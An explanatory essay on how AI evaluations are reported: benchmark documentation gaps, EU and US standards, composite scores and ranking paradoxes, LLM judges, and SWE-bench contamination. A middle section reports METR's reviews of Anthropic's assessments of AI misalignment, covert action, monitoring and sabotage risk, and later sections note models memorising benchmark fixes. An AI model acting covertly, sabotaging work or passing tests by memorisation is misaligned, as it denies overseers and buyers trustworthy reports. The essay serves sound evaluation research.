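Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Their three main findings sound similar but are based on counts of different things.

Of 50,461 scores, each for one combination of model, benchmark and metric path, 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. The maximum response length was missing from 95.6% of them and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the plan and limits of the test were always missing. These settings can matter a great deal. For example, a length limit probably cut off many of Phi-4-Reasoning's maths answers.

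For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both developers and outsiders had reported results, the developers' records contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

The second finding is that the median benchmark has 3 of the 28 documentation fields filled in, a completeness of 10.7%. Most benchmarks have a score and a score type on record, but little about what they measure or how to interpret them.

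This figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. The tool takes much of its information from cards that another program writes, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The rest had no card even if their papers explained everything. The same problem affects the first finding, since a temperature reported in a paper's appendix counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database. The audit is good evidence that readers can't find this information in one place, but weaker evidence that evaluators never published it.

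The third finding is that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have results reported by only one party, so there is no second report to compare them with. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones, so most of the single reports came from other parties.

The audit found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model on the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. This doesn't mean that half of the other scores are unreliable too, because the sample is small and unusual, and people may be more likely to rerun a test whose result looks odd.

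### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires developers to declare their metrics. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Providers must also explain in their technical documentation why the metrics are appropriate for the system and, where relevant, give its performance for particular groups of people. The Act doesn't name any metrics, so a provider of hiring software could choose accuracy, recall or something else.

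These duties don't apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

One reason for the delay is a lack of standards. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has requested and officially listed. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on how providers should manage quality, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The European Commission hasn't requested any standards yet for general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini, and refers their developers to a code of practice.

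In 2022, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification on measuring the performance of classifiers. It is voluntary, and because it isn't one of the EU's harmonised standards, following it gives no presumption of compliance with EU law.

Guidance in the US is voluntary too. NIST released its draft on benchmark evaluations of language models, AI 800-2, for comment until 31 March 2026. A companion document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST intends it for buyers as well as for people who run tests. The guidance from the international measurement network, NAAIMES (2026), explicitly leaves out how to interpret results. Evaluators therefore have much less official advice on using a score to make a decision than on producing one.

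### A reader who accepts the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long report built around a conclusion. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on aims their developer didn't intend, argues in eight numbered claims that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. A list of limitations and an overall assessment follow.

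METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

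The difference matters for any later decision. If the risk is low because training has made the models trustworthy, the conclusion may hold for a more capable model trained in the same way. If it's low because the models aren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the risk has to be assessed again for each new model. Anthropic does list the possibility of sudden changes in capability among its limitations, but a reader who saw only that METR agreed wouldn't know which reason the conclusion depended on.

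Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes in wording and method.

In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with much more access to Anthropic's data. The review covers the risk of AI speeding up its own development. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone deciding whether to add safeguards would care more about the threshold than about the overall verdict.

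### Whether fuller reports change decisions

The evidence is mostly indirect. People who tried Evaluation Cards during the interviews generally liked them, and one called the time saved "huge". But Reuel and colleagues asked for opinions and didn't measure whether anyone chose a better model. They plan to study how people use the cards, and Dhar and colleagues recommend similar studies for EvalCards.

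For METR's October review, the reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, they judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples changed their view of that one safeguard but not their overall verdict. These reviewers are experts with time to read closely, and a busy manager might have skipped the examples.

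More detail can also mislead readers, because it gives them more slices and examples to misread. In Johnson and colleagues' study, it misled many of the students who tried to explain slices.

Researchers could test this directly by giving some managers a headline score and others the one-page report for the same pair of models, with the same stated costs, and counting how many in each group choose the model with the lower regret. A third group with a 60-page version would show whether the extra length helps or hinders. The researchers should include some pairs in which the model with the better headline score also has the lower regret, because the report would do harm if it led managers to reject that model.

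### Length, cost and selective disclosure

Readers can reasonably object to the length of a full report. The misalignment section of Anthropic's report runs to about 60 pages before its appendix, and few people deciding whether to use a model will read that much. Shortening the report would help them but leave METR with less to check. The two views in Evaluation Cards are a sensible solution because both draw on the same record. A summary may still omit the most important caveat, so its writer should start with the reader's decision and what would change it.

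Cost is a weaker objection to reporting the basic fields. To run the test, an evaluator has to choose a maximum response length or accept the software's default, so writing it down takes seconds. Cost can't explain why 95.6% of scores lack this setting. Other parts of the report, such as repeated runs of an agent and expert labels for slices, do cost money, and it makes sense to spend it where it could change the decision. The housing association, for example, would learn more from another 200 urgent messages in other languages than from another 2,000 in English.

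Selective disclosure is the hardest of the three problems to fix. Suppose a developer tests its model and an equally good rival on ten benchmarks and publishes only its wins, which will number five on average. It could fill in every field of a standard format for all five, and the report would look exemplary. The format reveals missing details about the published tests, but not the tests the developer left out.

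It would help if evaluators preregistered their plans, publishing the tests and metrics they intend to use before they see any results. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty in every record in the audit.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the second review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust, although they can't check the reasoning.

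Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this kind of trust isn't enough. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to rely on their judgement about difficult scientific questions. Readers should see enough of the evidence to form their own view, which would also let them tell careful evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited staff time will always leave gaps.

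When a company can't publish all its evidence, an outsider who has read both the full and redacted versions of its report can at least say whether the missing parts matter. METR did this in the spring for an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) draws on an unredacted copy and discusses the redactions in the public one. Such a review is useful only if the company lets the reviewer publish an unfavourable answer, so the report should state who had the right to change or block the review.

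## Headline scores, weights and the choice between models

A company choosing a model to answer customers' emails can have a thorough report on every candidate and still not know which to buy. Suppose it has tested four models on three criteria, with these invented results:

| | Requests resolved | Replies free of errors | Replies within ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 72% | 88% | 95% |
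| Model F | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Model G | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Model H | 70% | 85% | 60% |

Only H is easy to rule out, since E and F both beat it on every measure. The choice among the other three depends on how much a resolved request matters compared with a fast reply, and whoever designs a headline score decides that for every reader.

### For and against one declared number

The developers of E, F and G can each truthfully advertise a first place, unless the evaluator declares a scoring rule before the test, in which case only one of them can. A declared score also lets people compare this year's models with last year's and helps buyers who don't have time to weigh three criteria themselves, let alone forty.

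Developers who declare the score can still choose what to submit. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the best result, luck alone will raise that result by about 1.5 standard errors on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies' top scores on Chatbot Arena appear to correlate with the number of models they release. LMArena, which operates the site, disputes other parts of the paper. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that a claimed gain of more than 100 points from testing before release came from a simulation, not from Arena data. The correlation is also weak evidence, because a rich company can afford both to release more models and to train better ones.

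A more basic objection is that a single number hides a choice of weights. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky made this argument about language-model leaderboards in 2020, in *Utility Is in the Eye of the User*. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy gives no weight to size, speed or running cost, although a model that is slightly more accurate and ten times larger may be useless to someone building a phone app. They also noted that a developer seeking first place gains little from a small improvement unless it takes the lead, while a user benefits either way. They wanted leaderboards to report model size, energy efficiency and response time as well.

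### Five ways to combine the metrics

The winner among the four email models depends on how the company combines the criteria.

| Method | E | F | G | H | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 85.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 | E |
| Mean with the user's weights (70% on requests resolved, 15% on each of the others) | 77.9 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 70.8 | G |
| Mean win rate | 67% | 78% | 33% | 22% | F |
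| At least 85% free of errors and 65% within ten seconds, then most requests resolved | 72% | 80% | Fails | Fails | F |
| Pareto dominance | Stays in | Stays in | Stays in | Ruled out | None |

Even with equal weights, the metric that varies most between models has the most influence. Here that is speed, which ranges from 50% to 95%. If the company had counted replies within a minute instead, all four models might have scored above 95%, and E would have fallen behind both F and G.

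Dynascore, which researchers at Facebook and elsewhere introduced in 2021, combines accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness using weights that each reader can set. To put these measures in common units, it estimates how much accuracy the models on the leaderboard typically lose for a gain on each other measure. User-set weights suit buyers with different needs, but they also let a developer look for weights that rank its own model first.

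Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the criteria. It avoids the problem of scale by ignoring the size of each gap, so F's 2-point lead over E on errors counts as much as E's 25-point lead over F on speed.

Minimum requirements followed by one target work well for safety or legal limits, because a model can't make up for failing one by doing well elsewhere. But a small change in a limit can change the winner. If the company required 75% of replies within ten seconds instead of 65%, only E would pass.

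One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Checking for dominance requires no weights, but it rarely settles the choice, especially with many criteria. If two models' results were unrelated from one criterion to the next, one would dominate the other 25% of the time with three criteria and 0.2% of the time with ten.

### How HELM changed its scoring

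HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, began in 2022 with seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, calibration, fairness and efficiency. A year later, in *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) called the original "quite heavyweight" and introduced a smaller version with one accuracy-type metric for each task. They dropped the robustness and fairness metrics because these correlated well with accuracy, and dropped calibration because probabilities weren't available for many newer models.

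HELM Lite ranked models by mean win rate because Liang and colleagues thought it dubious to average metrics with different meanings, such as exact matches for exam questions and word overlap for translations. They acknowledged that a win rate means little on its own and depends on which other models are compared. GPT-4 came first overall, but a much smaller model, Yi-34B, was best at answering questions about stories.

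Some later HELM leaderboards report a mean score instead, including Stanford CRFM's long-document leaderboard (September 2025) and its *HELM Arabic* (2025). A mean is easier to interpret, but it brings back the problem of scale. On the long-document leaderboard, scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.70 for answering questions that draw on several documents, but only from 0.11 to 0.176 for summarizing novels. Summarizing therefore had little effect on the ranking, and Llama 4 Scout, which was the best at it, came eighth out of 11 overall.

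Even with these few models, ranking the same results by mean win rate instead would move Llama 4 Maverick from fifth to second and GPT-4.1 mini from second to joint fourth. GPT-4.1 would come first under both methods.

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* states that the project entered maintenance mode in June 2026.

### Rankings that depend on the other models

An election also combines many rankings into one, so results from voting theory apply to benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. They adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It covers benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task, as mean win rate does. If there are at least three tasks and three models, and the tasks can rank the models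 in any way, no such benchmark can always meet these three conditions:

- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task decides every comparison.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two.

Mean win rate does not meet the third condition. Suppose we add two fast models to the email test. They resolve 40% and 45% of requests, 70% and 75% of their replies are free of errors, and 80% and 85% arrive within ten seconds. E beats both models on all three criteria, while F beats them on only two, so E overtakes F by 80% to 73%, even though the results of E and F have not changed.

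Adding a model can change the order of the others on real benchmarks too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 models on HELM's world history questions by accuracy, response time and output length, using a method that gives the same order as mean win rate. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

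Averaging scores avoids this problem, but other irrelevant changes can affect the average. If an evaluator replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones, the better models still tend to score higher, but the gaps shrink and the task counts for less in the average. Zhang and Hardt tested changes of this kind on seven benchmarks that average scores, and tested the effect of adding models on 11 that use ranks. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about which models were better, the more its ranking could change. They measured the largest change they could produce, so a typical change would affect the ranking less. Using only tasks that agree would make the ranking stable, but the benchmark would then give little more information than a single task.

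A majority vote among the metrics doesn't depend on other models, but it can produce a circular ranking. On formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The last result is hard to take seriously because GPT-3.5 was 25 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4 and won by being 0.08 seconds faster and using 0.17 fewer bytes per answer.

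They found circles like this in 51 subjects, but they searched through many sets of metrics to find them, so the count doesn't show how often a sensible set would produce one. In 41% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, the rankings had a structure that rules circles out in every subject. This structure exists when the models can be put in an order, for example from fastest to most accurate, so that each metric has one best model and its scores get steadily worse on either side of that model.

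### Naming a winner only when all allowed weights agree

A rubric can list sensible criteria and still not determine which of two answers is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone asking how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option and uses no more than 12 words. The rubric lists these four features as criteria but gives them no weights. If A's two strengths get 35% each and B's get 15% each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin.

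They call it silent value completion when a judge names a winner in such a case without stating the extra assumption it needs. Their remedy is to specify which weights are acceptable and check whether they all lead to the same winner. Let x be the list of differences between A and B on the criteria, with positive numbers favouring A, and let w be a set of weights that add up to 1. A's advantage is the weighted sum w · x. The evaluator calculates the interval

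[lowest w · x, highest w · x]

over all the acceptable weights. A wins if the whole interval is above zero, and B wins if it is all below zero. Otherwise the evaluator doesn't name a winner. In the campus example, the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40.

The same calculation can help the email company. Suppose its managers agree only that each criterion should get between 20% and 40% of the weight. E then beats F by 1.0 to 7.6 points and also beats G and H throughout the range, so the managers can choose E without agreeing on exact weights. Doctors who agree only on a range for the cost ratio can do the same.

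The rule can be too strict. If the managers allow weights of up to 60%, E's lead over F ranges from −0.2 to 13.0 points, so neither model wins under the rule. Choosing E would still be reasonable, because it could lose by at most 0.2 points and might win by 13, but the managers would have to state their reason.

### How LLM judges fill in missing weights

Pan and colleagues tested whether LLM judges withhold a verdict when they should. They wrote 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, and set five pass/fail criteria for the answers. In 1,345 pairs, each answer passed at least one criterion that the other failed. The researchers gave the judges the exact pass/fail results, so the judges didn't have to grade anything, and told them not to use weights or majority votes.

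Six open-weight models with reasoning off got every pair right when one answer dominated or the two were equal. When each answer was better on some criteria, the models wrongly named a winner between 9% of the time (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% of the time (GLM-4-9B). Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The 577 that didn't change all favoured the answer that was better on more criteria, although the instructions ruled out majority votes.

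Reasoning almost eliminated such mistakes. Three models with reasoning on made only two in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning only helps if the judge has a rule to follow. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the rule in its instructions, it never named a winner. Without a rule, it named one in 176 of the 400 cases (44%), and in 119 of those (29.8% of all cases) it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The required output format also differed between the two versions, which may explain part of the gap.

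A judge can also follow the rule and still get the criteria wrong. The researchers took 23 pairs of chatbot answers from MultiPref, a dataset of human ratings. In each pair, all four raters agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, and the criteria favored different answers. GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid verdicts, even when given the rule. In all 16, its own scores on the criteria showed no conflict, so checking only whether the verdicts followed from those scores would have found nothing wrong.

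### How often the weights matter

The rule would be impractical if it rarely produced a winner. Pan and colleagues tried it on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, where people judged each pair of chatbots on four criteria and overall. The table shows how often each rule produced a winner and how often that winner was wrong, with overall ties excluded from the second figure.

| Rule | Comparisons with a winner | Disagreement with the person's choice |
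|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Every weight between 20% and 40% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Equal weights, with a winner whenever the totals differ | 87.8% | 1.9% |

With the weight limits, another 2.5% of comparisons had a winner, and 3.9% of those winners differed from the person's choice. That error rate is about four times the rate for Pareto dominance, but still low. Dominance is so common here partly because people often called a tie on individual criteria. Petrova and colleagues report a tie rate of 65% for trust, ethics and safety.

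The researchers also tried a version that allowed safety to count for up to 55%. This version named no winner when a chatbot did worse on safety but better on the other three criteria. Its coverage was 79.7%, and it made 14 fewer errors than the 20–40% rule. A company that worries about safety might accept the lower coverage in return for fewer errors.

These results are quite encouraging for simple headline scores, since equal weights produced a winner in most cases and it was rarely the wrong one. But the same person gave both the criterion scores and the overall choice. Someone who preferred one chatbot may have scored it higher on every criterion, which would make any sensible weights appear to work well.

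A test on MultiPref supports this worry. Across 2,707 comparisons, Pareto dominance based on a rater's own criterion scores conflicted with that rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time. When the researchers instead used the average scores of three other raters, it conflicted 28.8% of the time. Whose judgements go into a score can therefore matter much more than the weights.

Learning the weights from a few choices didn't work very well either. The researchers used up to four earlier choices by each of 80 MultiPref raters to narrow the range of acceptable weights. This produced winners for 110 more comparisons, but about 15% of those winners didn't match the rater's choice. An evaluator who infers weights this way should check them against further choices before relying on them.

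### Whether leaderboard ranks predict later results

A score with sensible weights can still mislead a buyer if the ranking changes on the buyer's own work. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (June 2026) argue in the position paper *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that evaluators should judge agent leaderboards by predictive validity, meaning how well ranks on the leaderboard match ranks on tasks outside it.

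The main evidence is a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers compared teams' ranks on public tasks with their ranks on hidden ones, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For planning, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, so public ranks were fairly informative, even though those teams had only eight different public scores between them. For execution, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, but with so few teams the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45.

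Other studies in the paper found large drops in performance. The success rate on one benchmark was 84% for tasks about bearings and 43% for tasks about motors. It fell from 81% to 49% when the requests used the vaguer wording of a machine operator. Such drops matter to buyers, but they don't show that the ranking is wrong, because the order stays the same if every agent's success rate falls by half.

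Models sometimes rank similarly on different benchmarks. Stanford CRFM found a rank correlation of 0.90 between HELM's long-document and general-capabilities leaderboards. Patel and colleagues said their concern would no longer apply if most of their proposed tests showed a correlation above 0.85. The HELM comparison isn't one of those tests, and it covers language models answering questions, not agents.

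They propose three tests of whether an agent leaderboard's ranks carry over:

- Rank the agents on some of the tasks and check the order on the rest.
- Leave out a whole category, for example by ranking agents on chillers and testing them on hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the tasks, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details.

They would then rank agents by average performance, with deductions for unstable ranks and uneven results across tasks. This is another weighted composite, and they haven't set the weights yet. They also acknowledge that they have no data on real deployments, such as how often operators override an agent. The proposal to check predictions is good, but nobody has yet shown that their new score predicts better than a plain average.

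SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one if its code change passes tests that it can't see. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. A buyer who reads a score of 60% as "fixes 60% of our bugs" would therefore expect too much. METR doesn't treat the rejection rate as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

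### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. It became a standard headline score for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the score.

Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so the leading models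 had little room left to improve.

The problems and their solutions were also public, and models had seen some of them in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of particular fixes, and for one problem Gemini could do so from the ID number alone. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark instead of better programming. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

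OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

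Some broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70% from those alone, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks.

A set of metrics can also become less informative over time, particularly if they all use the same test problems. HELM Lite's separate tasks, for example, wouldn't have helped if all their questions had leaked. But readers would have had reason to doubt the SWE-bench scores earlier if a report had also included maintainers' verdicts on a sample of code changes.

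### A declared score beside a full report

A sensible compromise is to choose one score in advance, state its purpose, and publish it with the full results. Readers who share that purpose can use the score, and others can apply their own weights. Patel and colleagues suggest a short table of ranks, followed by a plot of cost against performance, detailed results and a statement of uncertainty. It would also help to report how far the weights can change before a different model wins. The email company could write that E wins as long as every criterion gets between 20% and 40% of the weight.

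This works best when there is a specific buyer. In the housing association's report, regret is the headline score because the repairs manager supplied the cost ratio, and anyone who disagrees with that ratio can recalculate regret from the error counts. A public leaderboard has thousands of readers, so no default weights suit them all. It could publish several scores for different purposes, but then developers could again advertise whichever made their model look best.

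Many people will also read just the headline score, however good the rest of the report is. For them, the compromise is no better than publishing the score alone. An evaluator can reduce the harm by listing any failed minimum requirement next to the score, so that nobody sees a model's high average without also seeing that it failed on safety.

Developers will still aim for the declared score, so evaluators need a plan for replacing it. They could audit the failed tasks once scores stop rising, as OpenAI did, and keep some tasks private to check for leaks. Scores from the replacement can't be compared with those of older models unless evaluators run both the old and new versions on the same models for a while. That costs money and may be impossible for models that their developers have withdrawn.
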